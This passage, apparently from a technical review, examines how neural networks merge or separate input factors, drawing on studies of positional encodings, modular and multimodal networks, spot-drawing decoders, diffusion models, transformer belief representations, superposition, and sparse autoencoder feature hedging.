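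Early merging also helps when the answer depends on a comparison. *SHAPE* (2022) reports results on SNLI, a task in which a network predicts whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. Early fusion reached 82.5% accuracy and late fusion 69.8%, while a network given only the second sentence reached 66.3%. A score for how much the two inputs work together was 42.5 for early fusion and 10.6 for late fusion. This score describes the network's predictions, so a network could score high even if it kept the sentences in separate blocks and compared them just before the output.

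No published experiment seems to have varied only the depth of merging and then measured factorization. Barnum and colleagues controlled the depth but measured accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly networks learned each input, so their results cannot show how common partial factorization is after early merging.

### Adding positions to words

Many language models merge two factors, the identity and position of each token, before their first layer. A transformer processes text as a sequence of these *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The original design adds a vector w for the token to a vector p for its position. The sum has no interaction between the two factors, but if the token vectors vary in every direction, no linear map can isolate the position.

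The two factors do interact in the next step, attention. For each pair of positions i and j, the network multiplies the vector at i by a matrix Q to obtain a *query*, and the vector at j by a matrix K to obtain a *key*. The dot product of query and key determines how strongly position i draws on position j. Multiplying out (w_i + p_i)Q · (w_j + p_j)K gives four terms:

| Term | Comparison |
|---|---|
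| w_i Q · w_j K | Word with word |
| w_i Q · p_j K | Word with position |
| p_i Q · w_j K | Position with word |
| p_i Q · p_j K | Position with position |

In *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, Ke, He and Liu (2020) argue that the two cross terms add noise, since a word has little to do with its absolute position in a text. They also object to words and positions sharing the matrices Q and K. When they plotted the four terms for a trained BERT model, the cross terms looked almost uniform. BERT had therefore learned to make little use of them, even though its architecture merges words and positions at the start.

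Ke and colleagues proposed an alternative, TUPE, that keeps word and position inputs separate. It compares words with words and positions with positions, using separate matrices, and adds the two results. It also changes how attention treats the position of a special token that summarizes the whole text. They tested these changes in models with 110 million parameters on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

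| Model | Average GLUE score |
|---|---|
| Positions added to words | 82.96 |
| Separate matrices, all four terms | 83.64 |
| Separate matrices, no cross terms | 83.81 |
| Full TUPE, including the change for the summary token | 84.47 |

Removing the cross terms raised the score by only 0.17 points, and Ke and colleagues conclude only that the removal does no harm. Using separate matrices brought a larger gain, 0.68 points, but that version also added the positions again in every layer. The change for the summary token added 0.66 points. Full TUPE also trained faster, scoring 83.33 after 300,000 steps, which was higher than the original design's score after a million. These are scores on language tasks, so they don't establish whether words and positions occupied separate blocks inside the models. Transformers can also learn to separate factors that are combined in a single input token, which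 is the main counterexample to the idea that early merging causes partial factorization.

### Rotating by position

Many newer language models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which merges words and positions inside attention instead of at the input. RoPE groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. It then rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, write each pair's contribution to the attention score as

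μ_q μ_k cos((s − t)θ + φ_k − φ_q)

Here t and s are the positions of the query and the key, and θ is the rotation per position. The arrows' lengths μ and their angles before rotation φ both depend on the tokens' content. Suppose θ is 30°. If φ_k − φ_q is 0°, the contribution is largest when the two tokens are at the same position. If a different token makes the difference 60°, the contribution is largest when the key is two positions before the query. The distance at which the contribution is largest therefore depends on the tokens' content.

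In their alternative, PoPE, content determines only the lengths and position determines only the angles. PoPE can also add a learned offset to the angle, which is the same for all tokens. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues tested it on a task that requires a network to handle content and position independently. The network reads a string of 20 to 40 different letters, then one of those letters and a relative position, such as three places to the left. It must output the letter at that position.

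| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fixed wave-like position vectors, added at the input | 1.9% |
| Learned position vectors, added at the input | 10.1% |
| RoPE | 11.2% |
| ALiBi in half the attention heads | 27.4% |
| RoPE on half the coordinates | 28.5% |
| PoPE | 94.8% |

With 52 possible letters, random guessing would be correct 1.9% of the time. The two methods that add positions at the input do no better than RoPE, which fits the idea that merging makes the task harder. But ALiBi also scores poorly, even though it keeps content and position separate. It adjusts the attention score by an amount that depends only on distance, so it has difficulty picking out one exact position. A method therefore needs precise positions as well as separation to solve this task.

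PoPE's advantage was much smaller on ordinary text. Replacing RoPE with PoPE lowered perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, from 21.55 to 21.33 in a model with 124 million parameters, from 18.88 to 18.55 with 253 million, and from 15.85 to 15.45 with 774 million. Average accuracy on six language tasks rose by less than one percentage point at every size. PoPE's advantage was clearer on texts up to ten times longer than those in training, where the predictions of models using RoPE became much worse.

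Another of their tests casts doubt on whether separation caused the gains on ordinary text. PoPE uses a smooth function called softplus to keep the lengths positive. When Gopalakrishnan and colleagues replaced it with ReLU, content still could not affect the angles, but perplexity was 21.55 and 18.90 in the two smaller models, about the same as with RoPE. Separation alone was therefore not enough to improve the predictions, possibly because ReLU sets many lengths to exactly zero, which blocks learning in those units.

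PoPE also requires more computation than RoPE because it uses twice as many rotations. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues estimate the extra computation for their largest model at 6% for texts of 1,024 tokens and 17% for 4,096. *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE* (2026) suggests a compromise that keeps RoPE's fast rotations for position and uses the slow ones for content.

### Separate modules

Modular networks prevent merging by giving different parts of a task their own hidden units. Jarvis and colleagues asked how complete this separation has to be. Each example in their artificial datasets has binary features, such as size, shape and colour, and identity features, each of which is active for only one example. The network has to output some features of both kinds. It can compute a binary output from the matching binary input or memorize the answer for each identity, but only the binary input helps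 with new examples.

Three binary features give eight possible examples. A network that uses only the binary inputs can learn the rule from any three linearly independent examples. Three randomly chosen examples are linearly independent 57% of the time, and four include three that are 91% of the time. A network that relies on the identity features has to see all eight examples.

Jarvis and colleagues prove that a linear network with one shared hidden layer always uses both kinds of input. We can calculate how much each kind contributes to the binary outputs for one of their datasets, which has three copies of the identity features. Gradient descent from small weights finds the solution with the smallest squared weights. This solution derives 8/11 (73%) of each binary output from the matching binary input and 27% from the identity features. Giving the two kinds of output separate hidden units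 doesn't change this, since the identity features can still influence the binary outputs. The binary outputs become independent of the identity features only if the network separates inputs and outputs.

These results concern the relation between inputs and outputs, so a linear map might still be able to recover both kinds of feature from a hidden layer. The results show that a partial split can fail to stop unwanted mixing. They also assume that the designer already knows which inputs belong together.

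Jarvis and colleagues then tested convolutional networks on images of three handwritten digits in a row. The networks had to label each digit separately, using 30 output units, and the whole number, using 1,000. In a network with shared layers, the error on the separate digits could not settle until the error on the whole number was low. The shared network also did worse on the separate digits in test images. When each kind of label had its own convolutional layers, the digit labels reached almost zero error on both training and test images. Both sets of layers received the whole image, so the improvement came from separating the targets, which agrees with the result from the two-output network above.

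### Shared units after separate branches

Factors can also merge in networks that process each modality separately at first, because the branches still have to meet in shared units. Chaudhuri, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse*, argue that these units can combine useful features from one modality with noise from another. The network then cannot use more of the noisy modality's useful features without also using more of its noise, so it learns to ignore that modality.

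They give a lower bound on the probability that a shared unit encodes features from different modalities. If there are m modalities and each branch has the same number of outputs, the bound is

m(m − 1) / m² = 1 − 1/m

This gives 50% for two modalities, 67% for three and 90% for ten. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe the increase as quadratic, but it levels off when the branches are equal in size. The bound equals the chance that two randomly chosen features come from different modalities, so it is informative only if training assigns features to units roughly at random. The linear networks above don't do this, because their targets determine which inputs combine.

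Their experiments used MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records, to predict deaths and readmissions. They increased the weight of a modality that the network would otherwise ignore and measured the *rank* of the merged representation, meaning the number of independent directions it uses. At about four times the normal weight, the rank fell sharply, to below that of a network trained on that modality alone. Two methods that retrain the separate branches largely prevented the drop. In one comparison, the better method raised the score for predicting deaths from 0.920 to 0.938, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

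The fall in rank suggests that the shared units acted as a bottleneck, like a layer that narrows from two units to one. But rank counts directions without identifying the factors that lie along them. A low rank could mean that the units mix the modalities or have dropped some features.

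## Can later layers mix factors that earlier layers kept apart?

Later layers can mix factors that a network receives in separate units, and some tasks require this mixing. It becomes a problem when the network learns it only for the combinations in its training data. Liang and colleagues showed this with networks that had to draw a bright spot at a position given as separate x and y coordinates. The networks failed at many positions whose x and y had each appeared in training, but not together.

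### Drawing a spot at a new position

The images are 28 × 28 pixels, and the spot fades outwards from its centre like a bell curve. The training set leaves out a square of positions, either in the middle of the image or in a corner. Every x value and every y value still occurs in training, because spots appear above, below or beside the withheld square.

Liang and colleagues tried several fully factorized encodings of the coordinates. The one-hot code uses 28 input units per coordinate, one for each row or column. The "bump" code uses the same number but also activates neighbouring units, so nearby positions have similar codes. The "ramp" code has only two units, one whose activation rises with x and one whose activation rises with y.

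The main decoder, a four-layer convolutional network with about 315,000 parameters, turned this code into an image. The experiment had no encoder to mix the coordinates beforehand, so any harmful mixing must have happened in the decoder.

The decoder failed with every encoding. Near the edge of the withheld region, it could sometimes draw a spot that overlapped with familiar ones. Further inside, it drew several spots instead of one. Fully connected decoders had similar problems.

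### Overlaying remembered images

The extra spots lined up with the requested row or column, as if the network had overlaid training images that shared either x or y with the request. To check this, Liang and colleagues gave the network the requested x with the average code of all training values of y, and then the requested y with the average code for x. The sum of the two images closely resembled the image the network generated for the withheld position.

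They describe this behaviour with a *binary kernel*:

K = δ_x + δ_y − δ_x δ_y

The kernel is 1 if two inputs share x, y or both, and 0 otherwise. The similarities between the images the network generated roughly followed this pattern.

Suppose the withheld square covers rows and columns 10 to 18, and we ask for a spot at (14, 14). No training image matches both coordinates, so the last term is always zero and the kernel reduces to δ_x + δ_y. Overlaying the training images with K = 1 gives a column of spots at x = 14 and a row of spots at y = 14. Both have a gap between 10 and 18, so the overlay is empty where the spot should be. The real networks relied more on the nearest training images, which is why they drew a few spots rather than a whole cross.

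The network has processed x and y separately here, but it has added their contributions when it should have drawn only their intersection. The kernel measure of factorization would score this failure higher than correct images. Single-factor terms make up two thirds of the absolute weight in the binary kernel. For correct images with spots one pixel wide, the kernel is δ_x δ_y, which has no single-factor terms.

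### What changes from layer to layer

Liang and colleagues then trained linear probes on each layer to predict x and y, calculated the layer's Jacobian score, and mapped how much the layer stretched small patches of (x, y) values.

The probes' accuracy and the Jacobian score both fell fairly gradually with depth. The Jacobian score dropped more sharply in shallow networks with the ramp code, probably because they have only a few layers to expand two numbers into 784 pixels. The stretch became increasingly uneven, especially in the withheld region. Liang and colleagues attribute this *warping* to the hole in the training data, since the network has to fit a complete square of possible inputs to a set of images with the middle missing.

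They conclude that warping remixes the factors and causes the failure. The measurements show that warping and the failure occur together in convolutional decoders, but there are several reasons to doubt that one causes the other.

The task requires mixing x and y, because a correct image combines them. If the spot is one pixel wide, the image is a one-hot code with a unit for every pair of coordinates, so no linear map can split it into a block for x and a block for y. The Jacobian score does not detect this mixing. Away from the edges, moving a symmetrical spot horizontally and moving it vertically change the pixels in perpendicular directions, so correct images score 1. Their stretch is also almost constant, so uneven stretch in the final layer is partly another description of the wrong images. This objection is weaker for earlier layers.

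Fully connected decoders warped the withheld region in the opposite way to convolutional ones, but they also failed. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues trained a convolutional network to draw a handwritten 4 at any angle except those between 160° and 200°. For the missing angles, the network overlaid the images at 160° and 200°. Two-dimensional plots of its layers remained smooth, so a network can overlay remembered images without obvious warping. Mixing of factors cannot explain the overlaying, because the task has only one factor, the angle.

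A better causal test would change the geometry of one layer without changing the training data or the rest of the network. The two remedies that Liang and colleagues tried improve performance on new combinations, but they do not isolate the geometry.

### Drawing each coordinate first

Both remedies encourage the network to represent each coordinate as a stripe in a grid laid out like the image, which could help it generalize. Suppose an early layer produces a vertical stripe at x and a horizontal stripe at y, both with brightness 1. Their sum is 2 where they cross, 1 elsewhere on the stripes and 0 in the background. Subtracting 1 and applying ReLU leaves only the crossing. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, so it can learn this step from positions seen in training and use it in the withheld region too.

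The first remedy changes the architecture. Each value of x and each value of y gets its own 28 × 28 grid of learned numbers, called an *embedding matrix*, and later layers combine the two matrices for the requested position. Liang and colleagues write each matrix as a weighted sum of simple patterns:

W = Σ_n λ_n v_n u_nᵀ

Here v_n describes how a pattern varies from row to row, u_n describes how it varies from column to column, and λ_n is its strength. The number of patterns with nonzero strength is the *rank* of the matrix. One penalty is on the entropy of the squared strengths, which favours matrices dominated by a few patterns. The entropy is 0.69 for two equally strong patterns and 0.06 if one of them accounts for 99% of the total squared strength. The other penalty is on the variance of the numbers within each v_n and u_n.

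With both penalties, the matrices developed clear horizontal or vertical bands, and the network could draw spots in a withheld corner. The stretch also became smoother. Liang and colleagues compared four versions of the training loss:

| Penalties | Error on familiar positions | Error on withheld positions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Lowest | Highest |
| Entropy only | Low | Slightly lower than with none |
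| Variance only | Higher | Much lower |
| Both | Low | Lowest |

All four versions used embedding matrices, so the architecture alone was not enough. The weak effect of the entropy penalty makes sense, because low rank doesn't favour stripes over memorized spots. A single spot has rank one, just as a stripe does. The variance penalty does favour stripes, because a stripe is constant along its length. If v and u have length 1, the penalty for a spot one pixel wide is twice the penalty for a stripe of the same width.

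### Adding stripes to the training data

The second remedy keeps the original kind of decoder and adds images of single stripes to the training data. A vertical stripe shows only x and a horizontal stripe shows only y, so the missing coordinate is set to −1. An N×N image needs only 2N stripes to cover every row and column.

Networks trained only on stripes drew crosses when given both coordinates. Adding some spots from outside the withheld region to the training data taught them to draw spots inside that region too. In a network trained on stripes and 50 spots, units in the first layer responded along stripes, while some units in later layers responded only near one position. The later layers still mixed x and y, but in a way that worked for new combinations.

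Liang and colleagues also measured how many training images a network needs to get both coordinates right 90% of the time. With spots alone, the number grew roughly as N³, where N is the image width. With stripes, it grew roughly as N. Their mixed dataset contained about 7N spots and 2N stripes, or about 250 images at a width of 28.

The accuracy test measures only the position of the strongest pixel. A cross is strongest where its arms meet, so a cross passes the test even though it isn't a spot. The result for stripes alone therefore shows only that the network finds the right position, and a network needs some spots to learn the right shape. Liang and colleagues found that the number of spots needed also grew only linearly.

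### Diffusion models in 2024

In *How Diffusion Models Learn to Factorize and Compose* (2024), an earlier study of similar images, Liang, Liu and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion about factorized representations. They trained diffusion models to draw spots or crosses and supplied the coordinates to every block of the network, not only to the first layer.

To examine the internal representation, the researchers joined opposite edges of the image so that each coordinate, x and y, ran around a circle. Encoding the two circles separately takes four dimensions, but the surface of a doughnut represents both in three. The trained model used about seven effective dimensions, four of which stood out, and it encoded x and y in nearly perpendicular subspaces. It also gave different values of x nearly perpendicular codes, almost as if they were separate categories.

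This may explain why the models were better at combining coordinates than at filling in missing values. In one test, the images were 32 pixels wide, and the training set had no crosses with x or y between 13 and 19. When only x was in the missing range, the model usually got y right and x wrong. Adding stripes at every position to the training set raised accuracy for both coordinates, even when both were in the missing range.

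Unlike the decoders in the 2025 study, a diffusion model trained only on stripes could not combine them and usually drew just one. It learned to draw crosses after it was also trained on images in which the stripes partly crossed at the border. The number of combined examples a network needs therefore doesn't depend only on the stripes.

In another test, the training set left out a square of combinations but included every individual value of x and y. The models still drew crosses accurately, regardless of the square's size or whether it was in the middle or a corner. Accuracy for spots fell as the square grew, slowly for a central square and quickly for a corner one. Overlaying training images would produce the same difference between crosses and spots. Images that share the target's x contain the correct vertical stripe and those that share its y contain the correct horizontal one, so adding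 them gives a complete cross, whereas adding the corresponding spot images leaves a gap where the target spot should be.

Stripes reduced the need for data here too. The number of images the diffusion models needed to reach 60% accuracy grew as N² with spots alone and as N with stripes. The difference from the N³ in the later study is hard to interpret because the two studies used different networks and accuracy thresholds.

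The 2024 study attributed the benefit of stripes to factorized internal representations, but the later experiment showed that such representations are not sufficient. Liang and colleagues now argue that stripes help because they teach the network to represent each factor in the layout of the output image.

### Beyond two coordinates

The bright-spot task has only two factors, both positions in the image. Each coordinate can therefore be drawn on its own as a stripe, but it is less clear what the equivalent would be for colour or style. Without a third factor, z, the task also cannot show whether a network that merges x and y can reuse their shared block with new values of z. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their task is a toy and do not expect the remedies to work everywhere.

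Pokel and Grewe (2026) reproduced the failure in *Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks*. As they added layers to their convolutional decoders, the error in the withheld region grew relative to the error elsewhere. When they withheld a ring of positions, the error there was 4.57 times as high as at familiar positions, compared with 1.04 times for their own architecture, which builds the weights for each input from a small selection of reusable parts.

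A decoder built to multiply a pattern for x by a pattern for y drew single spots in the withheld region with a mean squared error of 0.00002, but the error rose to 0.0073 when it drew two spots at once. Two columns and two rows cross in four places, so the decoder also drew spots at the wrong pairings. Separate processing helps the network handle a new pair of coordinates, but drawing more than one spot also requires information about which x belongs with which y.

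Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, tested diffusion models on rendered scenes with more objects than in training. Some models received the objects' locations as marks on a grid laid out like the image, and others received a list of coordinates. The table gives the largest number of objects with which each model at least sometimes succeeded.

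| Location input | Trained on 1–3 objects | Trained on 1–5 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with all objects marked | 7 | 10 |
| List of all coordinates | 3 | 6 |
| List, with local processing enforced | 9 | Not tested |
| Grid with one object marked | 2 | 3 |
| Same grid, with local processing enforced | 9 | 10 |

The full grid worked better than the list, which fits the idea that factors should be represented in the layout of the output. Enforcing local processing, in which each pixel's update can depend only on nearby pixels and nearby location marks, repaired models that had failed with the same training data and location input. This is stronger causal evidence than the layer-by-layer measurements, but it concerns unwanted influence between distant objects, and the models were tested on additional objects rather than withheld pairs of factor values. In SDXL, a large text-to-image model,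 Bradley found little sign that individual pixels depend on only a few parts of the prompt, but found evidence of such selective dependence in the model's learned features.

Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test of separate inputs in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* They trained diffusion models with about 90 million parameters to draw simple scenes, such as a sphere and a cube in specified colours. Each factor had ten values, and the training sets left out 0 to 80 of the 100 possible pairs. Accuracy on the missing pairs fell as more were left out, and it fell most for pairs of a colour and a spatial relation. More training images helped but did not prevent the decline.

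Jeong and colleagues then replaced the part of the network that encodes the requested factor values with a separately trained, frozen encoder that kept the values more distinct. This improved accuracy on missing pairs only marginally in a convolutional model. It helped a transformer-based model more, but accuracy still fell as more pairs were missing. So separate codes for the factors are not enough in these larger models either, though the researchers did not measure whether later layers mixed them.

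Other work links separation inside the network to better performance. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) added a training objective that makes the image generator MaskGIT predict continuous internal representations. The generator then handled new combinations better, and different factors shared fewer neurons. The objective could have improved performance in other ways, so this does not show that the reduced sharing was responsible. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that linear factorization is necessary for perfect performance when a model must identify the factors in an image. That is compatible with the bright-spot result, because a necessary condition may not be sufficient. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) notes that the link between separation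 and performance is least clear for factors that interact, as x and y do in the simple case of drawing a spot at their intersection.

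## Do transformers and language models keep dependent factors apart?

Language models learn to predict the next token from text that doesn't label the factors behind it. In experiments where researchers generate the training sequences and so know the factors, small transformers represent them separately even when the factors influence one another. It is harder to tell whether models of real text do the same, because nobody has a list of the true factors and the tools used to find them can mix features that the model separates.

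### Beliefs about hidden factors

Suppose two hidden switches, A and B, influence which tokens appear. A predictor can't observe them, so it has to use the probability of each setting given the tokens so far. Researchers call this set of probabilities a *belief*.

A joint belief gives a probability for each of the four combinations of settings, which takes three numbers because the probabilities add up to 1. If the switches are independent given the tokens, two numbers are enough. For example, if A is on with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.4, both are on with probability 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and the other combinations follow in the same way. But if the tokens show only that the two switches match, each switch is on with probability 0.5, and these two numbers don't show that the switches match.

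Shai and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, work out when separate beliefs are enough. They write the joint belief as a row of numbers η. Observing a token x changes it to ηT^(x), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, where the matrix T^(x) describes how the hidden factors behave when x appears. Suppose each factor has its own update, so that

T^(x) = T_A^(x) ⊗ T_B^(x)

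where ⊗ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. A belief that starts as a product of separate beliefs then remains one after every token. A linear map can turn it into separate beliefs in perpendicular subspaces without losing information.

The factors can meet this condition and still be correlated overall. Suppose every token contains a digit, 0 or 1, that depends on switch A, and switch B tends to turn on after a 1. A and B are then correlated across many sequences. But the tokens show the digits, and once we know those, learning the setting of A adds nothing to what we know about B. The starting belief must also be a product of separate beliefs about A and B, although a belief that starts out slightly correlated usually moves towards a product as tokens arrive.

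### Five processes in one token

To test which kind of belief a network learns, Shai and colleagues generated sequences from five hidden processes. At each step, three of the processes emit one of three sub-tokens and two emit one of four. A formula then packs the five sub-tokens into one of 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens. For instance, the sub-tokens 2, 0, 1, 3 and 2 can become

2 + 3·0 + 9·1 + 27·3 + 108·2 = 308

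The network receives only the number 308. Nothing in the data marks it as similar to token 307, which shares four of its five sub-tokens.

Three numbers with one constraint between them describe the state of each process, so a belief about one process varies in two dimensions. Separate beliefs about all five processes take 10 dimensions, while a joint belief takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. Many of those 242 account for little of the variance, so a perfect joint code needs only about 135 dimensions to explain 95% of it, while a perfect factored code still needs 10.

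The main network was a four-layer transformer with 120 activations per token. Training reduced the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance in its activations from about 100 to 11. A linear regression also recovered the correct belief about each of the five processes from the activations.

A lack of space doesn't seem to explain this result. The network's 120 activations were too few for the joint code, but networks with 480 activations gave similar results, as did training on sequences of 33 and 101 tokens instead of 8. By contrast, the autoencoders that merged correlated features did so only when they had too few dimensions.

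The separation starts in the token *embeddings*, the vectors a transformer looks up before its first layer. In the trained network, the 432 embeddings varied noticeably along about 12 dimensions, the number we would expect if each sub-token were encoded separately. Three equally distinct options form a triangle, which has two dimensions, and four form a tetrahedron, which has three. Three of the sub-tokens have three options and two have four, so the total is 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12.

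Packing five factors into one token is therefore mild early merging. Each of the 432 combinations has its own entry in the look-up table, so the packing loses no information, and training can place each vector wherever it is useful.

### Finding each factor's subspace

Shai and colleagues varied one factor at a time to test whether each factor has its own dimensions, which a total count of 11 doesn't establish. They fixed the sub-token sequences of four processes, generated many sequences for the fifth, and subtracted the average activation. They repeated this for many choices of the four fixed sequences, pooled the results, and found the directions along which the activations varied most.

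If we again split an activation into single-factor effects and an interaction, fixing y and subtracting the average over x leaves

e_x(x) + i(x, y)

The interaction stays in the data and usually adds directions to those of e_x. So if a factor takes up more dimensions than its belief requires, the network may not have fully separated it.

The numbers of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance in each of the five factors added up to 14, compared with 10 in theory. If the two processes with four sub-tokens needed four dimensions each and the other three needed two each, that would account for the excess. All five sets of data together spanned only 12 dimensions, so the subspaces still shared some directions.

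Shai and colleagues treat matching totals as a sign that the subspaces are perpendicular, but matching totals show only that the subspaces share no direction. Two lines at 60° span two dimensions, just as perpendicular lines do. If the activations vary equally along both lines, the 95% rule counts two dimensions whenever the angle between them is above about 26°.

Their other measure averages the squared cosines of the angles between two subspaces, so it is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when one contains the other. During training, this overlap fell sharply for all ten pairs of factors, but only along each factor's two strongest directions, which carry most of the belief about that factor. The weaker directions continued to overlap, so the factorization is close but not exact.

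### A chain of dependent factors

In the next experiment, the processes formed a chain. The sub-token one process emitted determined which of several sets of rules the next process followed. The processes were correlated but still independent given the tokens, so the theory again predicts separate beliefs.

The trained network matched this prediction. Ten dimensions explained 95% of the variance, and a linear regression recovered all five beliefs. Changing one process in the chain changes those after it, so the one-at-a-time procedure doesn't work here, and the evidence doesn't include a measurement of the angles. Shai and colleagues tested only one set of rules for the chain, so the result doesn't show whether a stronger dependence would have led to merging.

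This representation is fully factorized if we treat the hidden states as the factors, since each has its own block. The same activations are partly factorized if we treat the five streams of sub-tokens as the factors. The sub-tokens of the first process set the rules of the second, so the correct belief about the second process, and therefore its block, depends on both streams.

### When separate beliefs are not enough

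Separate beliefs were optimal in the experiments so far. To see what happens when they are not, Shai and colleagues gave each token a probability ε of being replaced with a random one.

This noise links the factors. Suppose that two switches are each on or off with equal probability, and that a token reports both settings. With probability 0.3, however, one of the three wrong reports replaces it. After a report that both are on, the probabilities are:

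| | True belief | Product of separate beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Both on | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Only A on | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Only B on | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Both off | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Each switch is on with probability 0.8. Suppose we learn that A is off. The report must have been false, and the probability that B is on falls to 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. Separate beliefs about A and B would leave it at 0.8.

Shai and colleagues trained networks at eight noise levels (ε) from 0 to 0.5. At every level, the activations first collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They later expanded, and they expanded more when there was more noise. Up to ε = 0.05, the final representation differed only slightly from the one learned without noise. From ε = 0.1, it needed more dimensions, but even at the highest noise levels it remained closer to the factored code than to the joint one.

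They conclude that transformers have a built-in bias toward factoring, since the networks passed through the factored code even when it made their predictions worse. A simpler explanation is that gradient descent tends to learn strong patterns before weak ones, as it does in linear networks, and separate beliefs may be the strong pattern. In the example with two switches, the separate beliefs capture 86% of the information in the report. A better test for the bias would use data in which the links between factors help prediction more than the separate beliefs do.

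One possible interpretation of the later expansion is that factors merge pair by pair, producing a sequence of partly factorized states. The table shows how many dimensions such states would need for five factors with two-dimensional beliefs, if every dimension counted.

| Joint beliefs | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| One pair | 14 |
| Two pairs | 18 |
| One group of three | 30 |
| One group of three and one pair | 34 |
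| One group of four | 82 |
| All five | 242 |

But a network that uses 14 dimensions may have added four directions that each depend on all five factors, instead of merging one pair of factors. The noise makes this plausible, because a false token is false about every process at once, so a network might gain most by tracking how reliable recent tokens are. A direction that tracks this would depend on all the factors, unlike a block in a partly factorized representation, which depends on only some of them.

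The published counts aren't enough to distinguish these cases. Because the hidden processes themselves stay independent in the noise test, one could vary two at a time and check which pairs interact.

Dimension counts are also hard to interpret in recurrent networks. On the original task without noise, a simple recurrent network needed about 10 dimensions with 32 activations and about 16 with 64. With 256 activations, enough for the full joint code, its representation was still closer to the factored one. The extra dimensions could mean that the network merged some factors or that it stored separate factors less compactly.

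### Words that occur together

Real text has far more *features*, or properties such as the presence of a particular word, than a network has dimensions. A network can store the extra features by giving them directions that aren't perpendicular, which is called *superposition*, but the features then interfere with each other.

The Wikipedia autoencoders that Prieto and colleagues trained show when this interference is useful. If f_i is 1 when word i is present and 0 otherwise, and w_i is the word's direction, the network's output for the word is

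ReLU(‖w_i‖² f_i + Σ_(j≠i) (w_i · w_j) f_j + b_i)

The first term comes from the word itself, the sum is the interference from other words, and b_i is a bias.

Suppose three words nearly always occur together and a network represents them all with the same direction, so it stores how many of them occurred but not which ones. Suppose also that this direction has squared length 0.5 and each word's output has a bias of −0.5. If all three words are present, each output is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, which is correct. If none is present, ReLU turns −0.5 into 0, which is also correct. But if only one is present, all three outputs are 0, which is wrong for the word that is present.

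This sharing reduces the total squared weight. Three separate directions of length 1 have a total squared length of 3, compared with 1.5 for the shared direction. More generally, Prieto and colleagues show that giving d features their own unit-length directions requires a total squared weight of about d, while projecting them onto m dimensions requires only m. Weight decay therefore favours shared directions when the features are correlated.

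The real networks handled "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members much like the three words in the example. They reconstructed these words fairly well in ordinary passages, with R² above 0.5, but R² was close to zero when a word appeared by itself. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the test passages that contained it. A high R² on natural text is weak evidence that a network encodes a word separately, because the network may be inferring the word from other words that usually appear with it.

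Other words were easier to separate. No two months had perpendicular directions, but a linear decoder could still undo the mixing and recover the months with an R² of 0.98. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder reached an R² of 0.5 for the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder to reach that threshold. As the networks grew, the months became perpendicular while the first ten Roman numerals still overlapped, so a network can separate one group of correlated features and leave another mixed.

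Shared directions can make a network vulnerable when features occur in unusual combinations. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that an attacker can produce such combinations deliberately. For small networks with a narrow layer, they used the feature directions to predict which input changes would best fool the network. These predictions closely matched the most effective changes, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. They describe it as an open question whether networks generally filter out interference between features or use it.

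The word autoencoders are much simpler than language models. They reconstruct a list of words instead of predicting text, and they use the same weights to encode and decode. But they reproduce patterns that researchers have seen in language models, such as clusters of related words and months arranged in a circle. This makes the explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it.

### Mixing that comes from the tool

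Researchers often study language models through sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few active latents. Chanin and colleagues show that the autoencoder itself can merge two features into one latent, which they call *feature hedging*. A latent that responds to both features is therefore not enough to show that the model has merged them.

In one of their examples, the activations contain two perpendicular features, f₁ and f₂, so the model keeps them fully apart. f₂ never occurs without f₁. Suppose f₁ occurs alone 30% of the time and with f₂ 10% of the time, and the autoencoder has a single latent. If the latent points exactly along f₁, it misses f₂ whenever f₂ occurs, for an average squared error of 0.1.

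Now tilt the latent by an angle θ towards f₂. The error becomes

0.3 sin²θ + 0.1 (1 − sin 2θ)

which is lowest when tan 2θ = 2/3, or θ ≈ 17°. The error is then 0.07, or 30% less than before. The tilted latent describes neither feature correctly, but it gives a better reconstruction.

A stronger penalty on active latents doesn't prevent this, because the tilt doesn't make the latent active more often. When two features occur together less often than chance would predict, the latent includes a negative component of the second feature. When they are independent, the latent represents only the first feature, but the autoencoder's bias absorbs part of the missing one.

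The same thing seems to happen with real models. Chanin and colleagues added one latent to an 8,192-latent autoencoder trained on Gemma-2-2b. The new latent responded to style sheet links in web pages. The old latent that lost the largest share of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often used in such links. Before the addition, the old latent had apparently represented both.

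Widening the autoencoder reduces hedging but encourages the opposite problem, *feature absorption*. For example, a latent for US cities may not respond to New York because a more specific latent for New York responds instead. Matryoshka autoencoders, which train narrow autoencoders inside wider ones, reduce absorption but increase hedging. Chanin and colleagues balanced the two problems by giving the narrow autoencoders less weight, which improved several test scores but didn't eliminate either problem.

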